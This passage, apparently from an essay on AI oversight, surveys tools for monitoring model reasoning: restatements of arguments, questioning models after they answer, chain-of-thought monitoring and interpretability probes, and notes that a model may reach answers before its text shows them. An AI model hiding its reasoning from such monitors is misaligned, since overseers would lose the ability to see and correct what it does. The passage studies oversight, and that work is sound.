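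A good restatement of the argument for human readers can show why each part is there and which parts might work elsewhere. Rubinstein's guide restates the Riemann proof for number theorists, and the translator model proposed after Kirchner and colleagues' work would restate solutions to ordinary problems. But restating an argument takes time, which an agent's overseer, unlike mathematicians, often doesn't have. A restatement also explains only the argument, so it can't show how the model will behave on the next task.

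OpenAI has tried a quicker version, in which researchers ask the model about its reasoning after it has answered, for example whether it used a hint. This made models easier to monitor, especially when they had reasoned only briefly at first. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought that the model wrote while considering the question, and the improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply. The results are preliminary. The technique also depends on the chain of thought remaining informative, so it can keep that evidence useful for longer but can't replace it.

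Of the substitutes, only reading a network's internal activity could reveal a computation that the text doesn't describe. Lindsey and colleagues used this approach to discover how Claude does addition, and Boppana and colleagues used it to find that R1 had often reached an answer before the text gave one. Some companies are starting to use simple probes in their products, but the more ambitious techniques are still mostly research tools.

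None of these methods is mature enough yet to make up for what overseers are losing elsewhere. Even with better tools, someone would have to describe the findings in words. If a network uses a concept that people don't have, the description has to use the nearest existing words, and an overseer who reads only the description may mistake the concept for one she already knows.
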